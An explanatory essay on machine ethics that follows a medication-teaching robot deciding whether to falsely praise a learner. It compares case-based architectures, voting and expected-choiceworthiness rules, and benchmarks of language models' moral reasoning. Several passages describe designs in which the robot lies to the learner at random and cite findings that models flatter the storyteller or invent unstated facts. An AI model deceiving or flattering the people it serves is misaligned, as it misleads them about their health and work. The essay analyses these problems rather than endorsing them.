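Six cases leave some large gaps. The principle ranks an action higher if it does better at staying in lane, regardless of what happens to people, and also if it does better at preventing imminent harm, even if the car leaves its lane. If the car could stay in its lane only by hitting someone, the principle would rank both staying above swerving and swerving above staying. None of the six cases set these duties against each other, so the program never had to choose between them. The Andersons say that further cases would probably refine the principle.

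### How often other ethicists agreed

The Andersons tested their principles by asking five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about four subjects: reminding patients to take medication, reconsidering treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists gave the same answer as the program 123 times out of 140 (88%). On every question, a majority agreed with the program.

One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. The other four agreed with it 95 times out of 112, or 85%. About 60% of the questions came from the cases used to train the program. For those questions, the test shows that other ethicists share the original verdicts, but not that the program can extend them to new cases.

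The ethicists disagreed with the program most about treatment, where a health worker must either accept a patient's refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The Andersons think a machine is less likely to face such a sensitive decision. But a pill robot that decides whether to press on with a frustrated learner faces a fairly similar choice.

The Andersons expected more agreement if they reworded the questions to make the ethical features more obvious. That would probably work, since an ethicist who reads a short description has to guess at features that the program receives as numbers. A robot would have to guess those features itself during a lesson, and the test didn't cover this step.

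### When GenEth lacks a feature

GenEth can sometimes reveal that a fact is missing. An ethicist might enter two pill lessons with identical scores but prefer the truth in one and false praise in the other. The program detects a contradiction, because the same action can't be right in one case and wrong in another if both cases have the same morally relevant features. The ethicist then has to find a difference between the cases, and might add a new feature or widen the range for harm so that unchecked pills can score worse than checked ones.

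This works only if someone enters both cases during training. Once the robot is giving lessons, nobody supplies a second verdict, and an unrecorded feature can't affect the scores.

In the driving cases, the ethicist would leave a speeding driver in control if the satellite navigation is set for a hospital, but would have the car take over if the driver is far above the limit for no discernible reason. A driver rushing an injured passenger to hospital by a familiar route might not set the navigation. The car would then give this driver the same scores as a reckless one and take over, with no sign that anything was wrong.

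The Andersons leave the uncertainty about such facts to other parts of the machine, which would have to estimate each feature's value and how likely that value is to be correct. If designers later add a feature for the nurse, they also have to recheck the old cases, because a 0 for that feature could mean that the nurse made no difference or only that nobody had asked about her.

### Looking up a similar case

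Chen and colleagues don't try to derive a principle. Their architecture keeps a separate set of stored cases for each of the five frameworks and another for folk judgements. Besides its labels for performance and mood, each case has a probability for each action, which the team calculated from the survey answers. The robot chooses what to do in five steps:

1. It takes the framework that its designers selected in advance.
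2. It labels the learner's current performance and mood.
3. It measures how far these labels are from those of each case stored under that framework, and retrieves the nearest case.
4. It chooses between deception and truth with a weighted roulette wheel, on which an action with a probability of 0.2 takes up a fifth of the wheel.
5. It makes a second random choice among gestures that express the action, so that its movements don't become repetitive.

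The frameworks therefore never meet. If utilitarians and Kantians disagree about a lesson, the outcome depends on which set of cases the designers picked.

For step 3, the team suggests the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between labels. There are only four kinds of lesson, so a framework that has a case for each kind always has an exact match, and the measure of similarity makes no difference until someone adds labels.

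Suppose the team adds a label for whether a nurse checks the pills. In the current lesson, the learner is doing badly and is frustrated, and nobody checks the pills. One stored case differs only in the learner's mood, and another differs only in that a nurse checks. Both are at a distance of 1, so the robot has no reason to prefer either, although a utilitarian would say that the check matters far more than the mood. The designers could give the label for the check more weight, but the check matters much less to a Kantian, so each framework would need its own measure of similarity.

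The roulette wheel is a stranger choice, because random variation is harmless in a robot's gestures but not in whether it lies. In the team's illustration, the robot uses utilitarian cases with a calm learner who has just made a mistake, and the wheel selects deception. If 80% of ethicists reject false praise and 20% accept it, the robot will lie in about one such lesson in five. Over ten such lessons, the chance of at least one lie is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

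Following the majority would be better than spinning the wheel. If the majority has an 80% chance of being right, so does a robot that always follows it. If the wheel has an 80% chance of landing on the majority's choice, a robot that spins it is right only when it lands on the correct choice, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time.

The 20% who favoured lying might also have been thinking of vitamins while everyone else was thinking of heart medicine. The Andersons would treat opposite verdicts on identical cases as a sign of a missing feature, but here the verdicts set the probabilities for a random choice. The robot therefore lies in a random fifth of its lessons, when perhaps it should lie only in those where the pills are harmless.

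This robot also can't detect that a feature is unrecorded, because lessons with blood thinners and lessons with vitamins can match the same stored case perfectly. Borenstein and colleagues list several features that may matter, including the person's age, the level of risk, and whether one deceives someone or merely lets another person cheat, and they acknowledge that they studied only a few. Chen and colleagues say that the robot could learn new cases as it works with people, which would make it more adaptive. But new cases with the old labels could only change the odds for lessons with those labels, so somebody would still have to notice that a label was missing.

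The team reported no evaluation of the architecture in 2022, only plans to test it with focus groups and with people interacting with robots. In a later abstract, *Robots, Case-based Reasoning, and ChatGPT*, Arkin, Borenstein and colleagues say that the architecture generates responses for humanoid robots from the survey data, but they give no results on whether anyone found those responses acceptable. The project's grant ended in January 2024. Borenstein and his co-authors write that there are too many concerns at present to deploy an "ethical" robot that tries to reason like a human.

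### Emotions as the arbiter

The robot was originally meant to choose its framework during the lesson. Arkin and colleagues proposed in 2019 that each framework should recommend an action and that an "arbiter" in the software should choose among them. The choice would depend on the situation and on moral emotions such as guilt, shame and empathy, which the robot would detect in people or simulate in itself. One aim was to reduce the guilt, shame and frustration that people may feel when dealing with a robot.

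The team adapted a psychological model of guilt, which Arkin had already used to make a robot less likely to repeat a harmful act. For empathy, robot i in situation j would calculate

Empathy(i, j) = aⱼ(βⱼ − θᵢ)

where βⱼ is how strongly the situation evokes empathy, θᵢ is the robot's threshold, and aⱼ is a number from 0 to 1 for how much the situation calls for an empathic response. Suppose a frustrated learner has a β of 6, a calm one has a β of 3, the threshold is 2, and a is 0.5. (These values are invented.) The robot's empathy is then 2 for the frustrated learner and 0.5 for the calm one. A designer still has to decide how much empathy should move the robot from Kantian ethics to, say, the ethics of care. That is a moral decision, and the formula can't make it.

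Arkin and colleagues argue that this flexibility would make decisions more robust, and note that people also decide differently when they face the same situation again. In an abstract from the same project, *Kantian one day, Consequentialist the next*, the team hopes to "perhaps sidestep" disagreement about which moral theory is correct.

The title of that abstract suggests the objection that a robot which switches theories can act inconsistently. For example, it might follow Kant on Monday and promise the learner that it will point out every mistake. On Tuesday the learner is upset, so the robot switches to utilitarianism and says that a badly filled organiser is correct. The learner believes this because of Monday's promise. Following either theory throughout might have avoided this, since a Kantian robot would have kept the promise and a utilitarian one might never have made it.

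Switching can also be unfair. Two learners with the same pills and the same mistakes might be told different things because one of them hides frustration better. People may also learn to exploit it. For example, a child might sulk after finding that it makes the robot lose at Connect Four. This worry is greater in Penn State's *S&AS*, a description of the grant, because the robot chooses the action that best fits a person's expectations and "existing biases", so someone who expects flattery would presumably get it.

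The frameworks can already take a learner's frustration into account, because the ethicists gave separate answers for calm and frustrated learners, and mood is one of the two labels on every stored case. Frustration may be a morally relevant reason to treat learners differently, but if mood also selected the framework, the robot would count it twice.

Choosing a framework based on the robot's role, another option considered in the same abstract, seems easier to defend. A clinic could announce that its robots follow one theory in medicine lessons and another in games, and no learner could change this by becoming upset. The 2022 architecture doesn't include moral emotions, though Chen and colleagues mention them as a possible extension.

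### Following the most credible theory

A robot can also use one fixed rule that takes several theories into account. Such rules usually start with a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, for each theory. In *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023) apply to machines some of the rules that philosophers have proposed for people who are unsure which theory is correct.

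Suppose the designers have a credence of 0.40 in utilitarianism, 0.35 in Kantian ethics and 0.25 in the ethics of care. The nurse refills the organiser after each lesson, and the robot can give false praise, encourage the learner truthfully, or bluntly list the mistakes.

- The utilitarian ranks false praise first, then truthful encouragement, then the blunt truth.
- The Kantian ranks the two truthful options equally, and both above false praise.
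- The care ethicist ranks truthful encouragement first, then false praise, then the blunt truth.

The simplest rule is to follow the theory with the highest credence. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman have defended a version called "my favourite theory". Following the rule here means giving false praise. Kuilman and colleagues note that it gives consistent choices and depends little on comparisons between theories.

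But the designers have a combined credence of 0.60 in theories that rank truthful encouragement above false praise, and the rule ignores this. The result also depends on how they count theories. If they divide their 0.40 credence in utilitarianism equally between act and rule utilitarianism, each gets 0.20 and Kantian ethics becomes the favourite. The robot would then tell the truth, although the designers' views have not changed.

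### A Borda vote

William MacAskill has proposed treating the problem as a vote in which theories rank the options. In a Borda vote, an option gets one point from a theory for each option the theory ranks below it and half a point for each tie. The option's score is the sum of its points from all the theories, weighted by the credence in each theory.

| Theory | Credence | False praise | Truthful encouragement | Blunt truth |
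|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.40 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Kantian ethics | 0.35 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Ethics of care | 0.25 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | 1.05 | 1.425 | 0.525 |

Truthful encouragement wins with a total of 0.40 × 1 + 0.35 × 1.5 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.425. It is the utilitarian's second choice, and it isn't last under any theory. Kuilman and colleagues say that MacAskill defends Borda voting because it avoids options that people find unacceptable.

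A weakness of the rule is that its choice between two options can depend on which other options the designers list. Suppose they add two half-truths, "Most of these are right" and "Only a couple are out of place", for a learner who has got half of them wrong. The utilitarian ranks both between false praise and truthful encouragement. The care ethicist ranks them between false praise and the blunt truth, because they comfort the learner less than full praise and are still untrue. The Kantian ranks all three falsehoods equally at the bottom. False praise now scores 0.40 × 4 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 2.70, and truthful encouragement scores 0.40 × 1 + 0.35 × 3.5 + 0.25 × 4 = 2.625. Adding the half-truths therefore switches the robot's choice from truthful encouragement to false praise, even though it would never choose either half-truth.

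MacAskill has suggested considering what region of the possible options each option covers, so that several similar lies wouldn't count as several separate options. Kuilman and colleagues doubt that this solves the problem, because any way of dividing up the options can leave out what some people care about.

The designers also need a source for their credences. They can't use the 2020 survey, because it didn't ask which theories are true. Kuilman and colleagues estimated credences from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decided whom a car with failed brakes should hit. For 51,122 people who had answered all thirteen of their dilemmas, they counted how often each person's choices fitted each of six principles, three utilitarian and three deontological. They then gave each principle seats in an imaginary parliament of 100 members, in proportion to its average credence,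 and compared ways of voting.

Borda voting appeared to do well on average, but Kuilman and colleagues do not claim it is better than the alternatives. The number of principles a decision respected varied a lot between dilemmas and depended on how the team had formalised those principles. They left out virtue ethics because they couldn't formalise it well, so people who think in terms of virtues were not really represented. They also warn that a machine may misapply a principle it has been given. If it learned to treat "halfway across the crossing" as "crossing legally", it would protect people for the wrong reason.

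### Why expected choiceworthiness needs a common scale

A Borda vote ignores how strongly a theory favours one option over another. Expected choiceworthiness takes this into account. The choiceworthiness of an option according to a theory is how strong the theory's reasons are for choosing it. The expected choiceworthiness of option A is

EC(A) = sum over theories of (credence in the theory) × (choiceworthiness of A according to it)

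This is the same calculation as expected utility, with theories in place of outcomes, and it allows for hedging. Kuilman and colleagues give the example of someone who isn't sure whether harming animals is wrong. If eating meat is seriously wrong on one view and merely pleasant on the other, avoiding meat may be best even if the first view is less likely to be true.

For the pill lesson, the earlier utilitarian values are 3 for false praise with a certain check, 2 for honest praise and 0 for the blunt truth. Suppose the Kantian gives −5 to false praise and 0 to the other two, and the care ethicist gives the three options 1, 2 and 0, in the same order.

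| | False praise | Truthful encouragement | Blunt truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism (0.40) | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Kantian ethics (0.35) | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Ethics of care (0.25) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | −0.30 | 1.30 | 0 |
| The same, with utilitarian values × 10 | 10.50 | 8.50 | 0 |

With the original numbers, the robot chooses truthful encouragement. But a utilitarian could equally have written 30, 20 and 0, because multiplying every value by ten only changes the unit, like measuring a table in millimetres instead of centimetres. This would never change what a utilitarian does, even under uncertainty about the nurse, but it makes the robot choose false praise.

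The calculation therefore makes sense only if one point of utilitarian value is worth the same as one point of Kantian value. Utilitarians can compare a learner's bad afternoon with a stomach ache, but nothing in their theory or Kant's determines how many bad afternoons are as serious as one violation of Kantian duty, and many Kantians would reject the question. If a Kantian scores a lie at minus infinity because no finite number is low enough, even a credence of 0.01 in Kantian ethics outweighs everything else.

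One remedy is to rescale the values so that each theory's best option scores 1 and its worst scores 0. Truthful encouragement then scores 0.87 and false praise 0.53, whatever units the utilitarian started with. But rescaling also treats each choice as equally important to every theory. If the "pills" were beads and the utilitarian thought the three remarks differed only trivially, those differences would still count as much as the Kantian's objection to lying.

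Badea (2022), in *Have a Break from Making Decisions, Have a MARS*, avoids putting everything on one scale by having designers sort values into layers. The machine adds up how far each action promotes or demotes the values in the top layer, and uses the next layer only to break a tie. If the designers put honesty alone in the top layer, the machine chooses an honest answer over false praise. As with the ranked classes of utilities described earlier, nobody has to decide how many points a lie is worth, but no amount of comfort can justify one.

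### When a theory is silent

All of these rules need a ranking of the options from every theory. Suppose the Kantian ethicists can't rank them because they don't know whether the learner asked for false encouragement before the lessons began. The designers then have to decide what to do with the Kantian theory's weight of 0.35.

One way to handle the Kantian theory's silence is to drop the theory. Dividing the remaining credences, 0.40 and 0.25, by their sum of 0.65 gives utilitarianism about 0.62 and the ethics of care about 0.38. Another is to treat silence as neutrality and give each option one Kantian point, as if all three were tied. The Borda scores are as follows.

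| Treatment of Kantian ethics | False praise | Truthful encouragement | Blunt truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| It ranks the options as before | 1.05 | 1.425 | 0.525 |
| Silent, and dropped | 1.62 | 1.38 | 0 |
| Silent, and counted as neutral | 1.40 | 1.25 | 0.35 |

Kantian ethics, the theory most opposed to lying, is dropped because a fact required to apply it is missing. This increases the weight of utilitarianism from 40% to 62%, although nobody has found a new reason to believe utilitarianism, and the robot gives false praise as a result.

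Counting silence as neutral leads to the same choice, because adding the same number of points to every option can't change their order. The two treatments can differ under other rules. Suppose the robot may lie only if theories with more than half of the total credence rank the lie first. Dropping Kantian ethics raises utilitarianism's share from 0.40 to 0.62, so the robot may lie. Counting Kantian ethics as neutral leaves that share at 0.40, so the robot may not lie. The treatments also differ under "my favourite theory" when utilitarianism is silent. If the designers drop utilitarianism, Kantian ethics becomes the favourite and forbids the lie. If they count utilitarianism as neutral, it ranks all options equally, so the robot may choose any of them.

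Similar problems can arise within a single framework. In the earlier example, two ethicists answered yes, eight answered no and twelve were uncertain. If a designer set up the roulette wheel with these answers but dropped the uncertain ones, as Chen and colleagues did in their comparison, the robot would lie 20% of the time, although only 9% of the ethicists had accepted the lie.

Neutrality is sometimes the correct interpretation. In some of Kuilman and colleagues' car dilemmas, everyone in danger was crossing illegally. A principle of protecting people who obey the law gives no reason to prefer either group, so both options should score 0. More information about the people would change this only if it showed that some of them were crossing legally.

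A score of 0 can also reflect missing information rather than the absence of an effect. In Badea's main example, Hal is a diabetic who will die unless he takes insulin from the house of Carla, who is also diabetic. Hal's life and Carla's life are in the top layer, and property is below them. Taking the insulin scores +1 for Hal's life and −1 for Carla's, while leaving it scores −1 and +1. The top layer is tied, so the choice depends on respect for property, and Hal leaves the insulin. If the machine had no information that Carla is diabetic, both options would presumably score 0 for her life, because Badea's system gives 0 to any value that an action neither promotes nor demotes. Taking the insulin would then win by +1 to −1, and the machine would choose it without accounting for the danger to Carla.

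The designers could therefore have the robot request facts when a theory gives no ranking. The robot can first check whether the answer could change its choice, by trying each ranking that the theory might give. If the learner didn't ask for false encouragement, the Kantian ranks false praise last and truthful encouragement wins. Suppose that, if the learner did ask for it, the Kantian would have no objection and would rank all three options equally. False praise would then win. Since the choice depends on the answer, the robot should ask, if asking isn't too much trouble.

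Sometimes a theory's missing judgement could not change the result, whatever it was. If we add justice theory to the original example with a credence of 0.10 and reduce the other three credences in proportion, truthful encouragement leads false praise by about 0.34 before justice theory is counted. Even if justice theory ranked false praise first and truthful encouragement last, it would reduce that lead by only 0.20. The robot can therefore safely choose without justice theory's judgement, which more facts about the pills might not supply anyway.

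If the robot can't find out whether the learner asked, it can divide the Kantian credence of 0.35 between the two possible rankings according to how likely each is. If q is the probability that the learner asked, false praise scores 1.05 + 0.35q and truthful encouragement scores 1.425 − 0.175q. False praise scores higher only if q is above about 0.71. A robot with no evidence of a request has no basis for setting q that high, so it should encourage the learner truthfully.

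## Can language models apply the theories and notice what is missing?

A robot that stores only performance and mood can't take a nurse into account until somebody adds a label for one. A language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text how to continue or answer a piece of writing, doesn't need the label. Designers can type in a description of the pill lesson, name Kantian ethics, and get back a verdict with reasons. The answer might also raise the question of whether anyone checks the pills, even if no programmer thought of a nurse. People already turn to chatbots for moral advice, as Richter points out, although their makers didn't develop them for this.

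To apply an ethical theory well with limited information, a model needs to be able to state what the theory claims, apply it in the same way to cases that are alike in every respect relevant to the theory, and recognise when a description omits a fact that could change the answer. It is possible to have one of these abilities without the others. For example, a philosophy student may recite the categorical imperative perfectly but not notice that a case about giving someone pills doesn't say what the pills are.

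### ETHICS and Delphi

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) introduced ETHICS, a collection of short scenarios with separate parts for justice, deontology (the ethics of duty), virtue ethics, utilitarianism and commonsense morality. Language models of the time did poorly on it even after training on similar examples, though the researchers thought the results were promising.

Each part measures less than its name suggests. *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese counterpart to ETHICS, covers duties that come from a role or a request, desert and impartial treatment, character traits, and people's well-being. In *Where Paths Split* (2026), which uses ETHICS, the utilitarian question is which of two situations is more pleasant. Most people can tell that an afternoon of practice is more pleasant than an afternoon in hospital. A utilitarian instructor also has to work out how likely each outcome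 is, which this question doesn't test.

The JETHICS team removed examples on which its raters were split. This leaves clear answers to score models against, but it may also remove examples where raters disagreed because a fact was missing. *Where Paths Split* reports a criticism that some scenarios in ETHICS itself lack the context people need to label them reliably. A model gets such a scenario right by making the same guess as the raters.

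Recent models do much better on ETHICS. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reports that Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small model, scored 0.93 and 0.87 out of 1 on two of the parts in English. In Hindi, it scored 0.13 and 0.93 on those parts. The drop from 0.93 to 0.13 may have more to do with the format of the model's answers than with its grasp of ethics.

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) introduced Delphi, which is unrelated to the survey method of the same name. According to *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), Delphi learned from 1.7 million examples of people's judgements about everyday situations, all from crowdsourced collections that included part of ETHICS. Users could type in any short statement and get back a comment and a label of good, bad or neutral.

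Delphi therefore predicted the judgements of ordinary people. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objects that it could only approximate the views of the people whose judgements it had learned from, and that an average of existing opinions cannot replace debate. Delphi also had no label for "it depends". Its neutral label covered acts that are morally indifferent or a matter of discretion, not cases where a fact was missing.

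Researchers now mostly test general-purpose language models, which can give a verdict and explain it, and many newer tests grade the explanation.

### Asking for facts that would change the answer

*ClarifyDelphi* (2022) describes a system that asks questions before Delphi makes its judgement. The system learns by being rewarded for questions whose answers could change that judgement. For false praise, "Does anyone check the pills?" should earn a reward, unlike "What colour is the organiser?", because yes and no could lead to opposite verdicts. The team also collected more than 30,000 clarification questions about social and moral situations, and found that the first two questions generally bring out the most important missing context. This is encouraging for a robot, since a frustrated learner won't tolerate many questions.

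A question can meet this standard and still not be worth asking. For example, asking about the nurse is of little use if a check is almost certain, even though the answer "no" would reverse the verdict.

The best question to ask also depends on the theory. Delphi's judgements aren't based on any named theory, so a question whose answer would change Delphi's judgement might not change a Kantian's.

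### MoReBench and its named theories

*MoReBench* (2025) grades models' reasoning about 1,000 moral dilemmas against rubrics written by 53 experts in moral philosophy, nearly two thirds of whom had doctorates. The rubrics contain 23,018 criteria in total, and a second expert reviewed each rubric. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). An answer earns weight by meeting positive criteria and avoiding negative ones, and its score is the percentage of the total weight that it earns.

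Simply adding up the weights causes the problem described earlier for rubrics. An average case has 23 criteria, with an average weight of about 2.25, ignoring the signs, based on the published percentages. One critically detrimental remark lowers the score by about 6 points out of 100, so an otherwise perfect analysis could recommend deceiving the learner about their heart pills and still score about 94.

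The team tested 14 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It focused on their "thinking traces", the working a model produces before its final answer, and used another language model to do the marking. On average, the traces satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harm, 53% of those about identifying relevant considerations, and 48% of those about weighing the considerations. (The paper's text gives lower averages, but these match its results for individual models.) A model's score was almost unrelated to its skill at mathematics, coding and general reasoning.

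Experts wrote rubrics for a separate test of named theories, covering 30 cases under each of five theories. Three of these are close to theories in the pill survey: Kantian ethics, Bentham's act utilitarianism and Aristotle's virtue ethics. The others are T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which judges an act by whether anyone could reasonably reject the principles that permit it, and David Gauthier's contractarianism, which bases morality on rules that self-interested people would agree to. The test omits the ethics of care and Rawls's theory, two of the hardest to apply to the pill lesson.

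Models averaged 65.9 for Kantian ethics, 64.8 for utilitarianism, 58.0 for virtue ethics and 56.7 for Gauthier's theory. The team suggests that the first two may appear more often in academic writing, or that common training methods may favour them. But each theory had its own cases and rubrics, so the differences could also come from some rubrics being stricter than others.

The models differed from each other by much more. For virtue ethics, scores ranged from 27.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 74.7 for Qwen3-235B, although every model's instructions specified which theory to use. A designer who picked a model for its Kantian reasoning would have to test its virtue ethics reasoning separately.

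A model that couldn't state Kant's theory would be unlikely to earn two thirds of the marks for reasoning from it. These results are therefore good evidence that models can state the best-known theories, and fair evidence that many of them can construct an argument from one. They don't show that a model reaches the same verdict as an ethicist. In a check on 30 cases from the main test, good essays by experts scored about the same whichever conclusion they defended (0.53 for one and 0.55 for the other). That is sensible for a test of reasoning, but the pill robot's designers need to know whether a model applying a theory gives the same answer (yes, no or uncertain) as ethicists applying it. No such comparison seems to have been published.

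MoReBench's dilemmas are also fairly detailed, averaging 195 words. The shortest has 44 words, while the description in the pill questionnaire suggested earlier has 28.

### Were the rubrics too strict?

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that MoReBench underrates large language models (LLMs). They gave models the experts' task of writing a rubric for each case. On a sample of 100 cases, rubrics by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 captured 84% to 89% of the content of the experts' rubrics, weighted by importance. The same models' ordinary answers to those cases scored only 68 to 72.

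Zhu and Lazar also found that many of the experts' criteria broke MoReBench's instructions, for example by requiring an answer to make two points at once. They had GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 criteria in the public half of the test and rewrite the ones that were too specific, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro review the changes. The revision changed 44% of the criteria and raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3.

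Some of the original criteria do seem unfair, but the easier test reveals less about the differences between models. Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, wrote rubrics that captured 86% of the experts' content, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's did, yet its ordinary answers scored 54. A model can apparently list general considerations that cover most of what an expert would mention, even if it can't apply them well. Zhu and Lazar concede that their method can't establish whether a recommendation follows from the reasons given for it.

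Zhu and Lazar's results also show that a model's score can depend on whether the marker reads its thinking trace or its response. Gemini 2.5 Pro's thinking traces ranked last among MoReBench's 14 models for identifying relevant considerations, but when Zhu and Lazar graded responses instead, it ranked first of 13. Companies usually publish only summaries of their closed models' thinking, so a trace may score poorly just because the summary is short.

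Models seem good at suggesting options that a survey leaves out. The 2020 pill survey, for example, didn't offer truthful encouragement. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) scores human and model responses out of 100 on criteria drawn from three theories. GPT-5 averaged 93 to humans' 77 on the deontological criteria, 85 to 74 on the utilitarian criteria and 89 to 73 on the virtue criteria. Both did worst on practical wisdom, one of the virtue criteria, where GPT-5 scored 79 and humans 59. But a response that a Kantian would like doesn't prove skill in Kantian reasoning, since someone who has never heard of Kant could also suggest checking Wednesday's pills together.

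### Does the same case get the same verdict?

In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) gave nine models three simulated jobs. In one, the model does technical support for a smart-home company and can recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already turned it down because of the cost. The researchers wrote each scenario in five wordings with the same morally relevant facts, raised the stakes in five steps, and ran every combination 100 times.

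If wording made no difference, a model would make the same choice about as often with all five wordings. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the largest gap between two wordings was 99 percentage points, so it almost always made a given choice with one wording and almost never with the other. For eight of the nine models, the largest gap was over 50 points.

Wording influenced philosophers too. In the disaster problem described earlier, the share who chose the gamble differed by 47 points between the two wordings. That figure compares the averages of two groups for one pair of wordings, while the models' 99 points are the worst result from many comparisons, so the two figures don't show that models are twice as unstable as philosophers.

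The models were sometimes consistent. Llama 3.3 had an almost perfect score in a scenario about a chemical leak. Most models also responded sensibly to the stakes in the smart-home job. Claude Sonnet recommended the upgrade in 96% of runs when it cost very little, and in 2% when it cost half the customer's monthly pension.

Libert and colleagues then added facts that settled each dilemma, much as knowing that a nurse refills the organiser might settle the pill lesson for a utilitarian. In one scenario, a customer asks a financial company's assistant about its data policy, and the assistant can either quote the details or provide a link to the policy. One settled version adds that the legal team has reported errors in the internal documents and that the customer would rather read the policy online. Claude Sonnet sometimes still chose to quote the details. Its score implies that it chose the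 right option in about 72% of the settled runs for this scenario. GPT-5.4 chose the right option every time, although its choices in the unsettled version had varied a lot with the wording. A model may therefore respond well to a decisive fact and still be unreliable without one, and the pill robot would most need a reliable model when no such fact is available.

Other studies have found similar effects in judgements about blame. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses everyday dilemmas from Reddit, rewritten in the first person or with one irrelevant sentence added, such as a remark about the weather. Changing the viewpoint or the question format altered models' verdicts without adding any moral evidence. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), Zhu and Lazar place unrelated material before a case and report that emotional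 material can shift models' judgements by more than 30%, even in cases that aren't very ambiguous.

Libert and colleagues didn't tell the models to follow a theory, and doing so might make their verdicts steadier. Researchers can test this by naming a theory and varying the description while keeping the moral conflict the same, as *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) does with deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics.

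Consistency wouldn't be enough, since a model that approved of false praise in every wording would be consistent. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) measures consistency and validity separately. A verdict is consistent if it stays the same when the order of presentation changes. The tests of validity include whether the model simply sides with the person telling the story. According to the paper's title, training models on moral arguments, with the models themselves providing the reward, makes them "decisive but pliable". A pliable model would be a bad choice for a learner who very much wants to hear that the pills are in the right place.

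### Do models notice that a fact is missing?

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) gave 12 published moral scenarios to six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They asked for a judgement, reasons, and any additional information that might be relevant. Members of the public answered the same questions, and the researchers kept the best human response to each scenario. Another 590 people then compared the responses in pairs.

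Four of the models did significantly better than the human respondents at naming additional information, but the advantage was small. The published estimates imply that someone comparing a response from one of these models with a human one would prefer the model's about 54% or 55% of the time.

The team worried that published scenarios already leave out irrelevant details, and that the models might have seen the scenarios in training. For a second experiment, it prepared 12 new scenarios that mixed relevant and irrelevant facts, and added responses from nine moral philosophers. This time three models did significantly worse than the public at identifying the morally relevant features, with implied preference rates of 41% to 47%. Only Gemini 1.5 Flash did better than the public at naming missing information.

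The philosophers did no better than the public on any question, perhaps partly because the judges were ordinary adults who chose the response that seemed better to them. They weren't asked to check whether a missing fact would change the verdict, so a response could do well by listing plausible questions that made no difference to it.

These results suggest that models from 2024 and early 2025 could name missing facts roughly as well as members of the public when told to look for them. A robot in a lesson would have to notice that facts were missing without being told to look. There seems to be no published test of whether current models do this in moral cases.

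*When to Stop Asking* (2026) studies the stricter question of whether a model can tell, in medical cases, if the missing facts could still change the conclusion. Its experiments add relevant information or irrelevant text to a description without changing whether the conclusion is settled, and examine how the model's judgement of whether it is settled shifts. A version for the pill lesson could add the learner's age, the name of the clinic and the number of lessons so far. These details would make the description look more complete, but a utilitarian would still need to know about the nurse.

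Whether a model can report missing information also depends on the answers a researcher allows. In the distractor study, one set of instructions lets a model reply "Not Enough Info" when a person has left out details that would determine the judgement. Another set allows only "good", "wrong" or "acceptable", so a model without those details has to guess, as the lay respondents did in 2020. A designer who wants a model to notice gaps should at least give it a way to report them.

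### Facts that a model makes up

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), which isn't about moral cases, distinguishes ambiguous requests from underspecified ones. The wording of an ambiguous request has more than one possible meaning. An underspecified request is clear but lacks information that the answer depends on, and nothing in its wording reveals the gap. A model that doesn't notice the gap can assume the missing fact without saying so and give a confident answer. In a conversation, an early assumption affects everything that follows, and the user may not discover it until the final answer, if at all.

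Suppose a model writes that a utilitarian would reject false praise because a missed dose of heart medicine could put the learner in hospital. The argument is sound and the verdict is probably right, but the description didn't include heart medicine. The robot might apply a stored verdict like this to a lesson with coloured beads. A conditional answer, such as "If the pills are dangerous, a utilitarian would reject the praise", is less impressive but more useful, because designers can see from it which fact to look for.

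Good writing can hide this problem. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) examined 13 models and found that nearly all of their explanations used the language of the two most advanced stages in a standard psychological scale of moral development, regardless of model size or prompt wording. In some of the models, the stated reasons didn't match the chosen action. A mature-sounding explanation is therefore weak evidence of how a model reached its verdict. The results also suggest that readers couldn't rely on an answer's style to detect invented facts, though this isn't evidence that models invent them.

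Zhu and Lazar's comparison of rubrics written by 11 models and by experts is more encouraging. The models' rubrics had 371 criteria about distinguishing facts from assumptions that the experts' rubrics lacked, and the reverse was true of 55. The models can evidently identify this distinction as a requirement of good analysis. But 371 criteria across 1,100 rubrics is about one for every three, and writing this requirement into a rubric is easier than following it.

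No study seems to have counted invented facts in moral justifications, although it wouldn't be hard. Researchers could give a model the 28-word description of the pill lesson, name a theory, and ask for a verdict with reasons. Two people could then mark each factual claim as stated in the description, conditional ("if nobody checks"), or invented. For each invented fact, the researchers could run the case again with the fact true and with it false. If the verdict stayed the same, the invention would be a small fault, such as assuming that the learner is a woman. If the verdict changed, the model would have judged a different case from the one it was given. Researchers should give ethicists the same test, because some of their answers in 2020 may also have depended on details they imagined about the pills.
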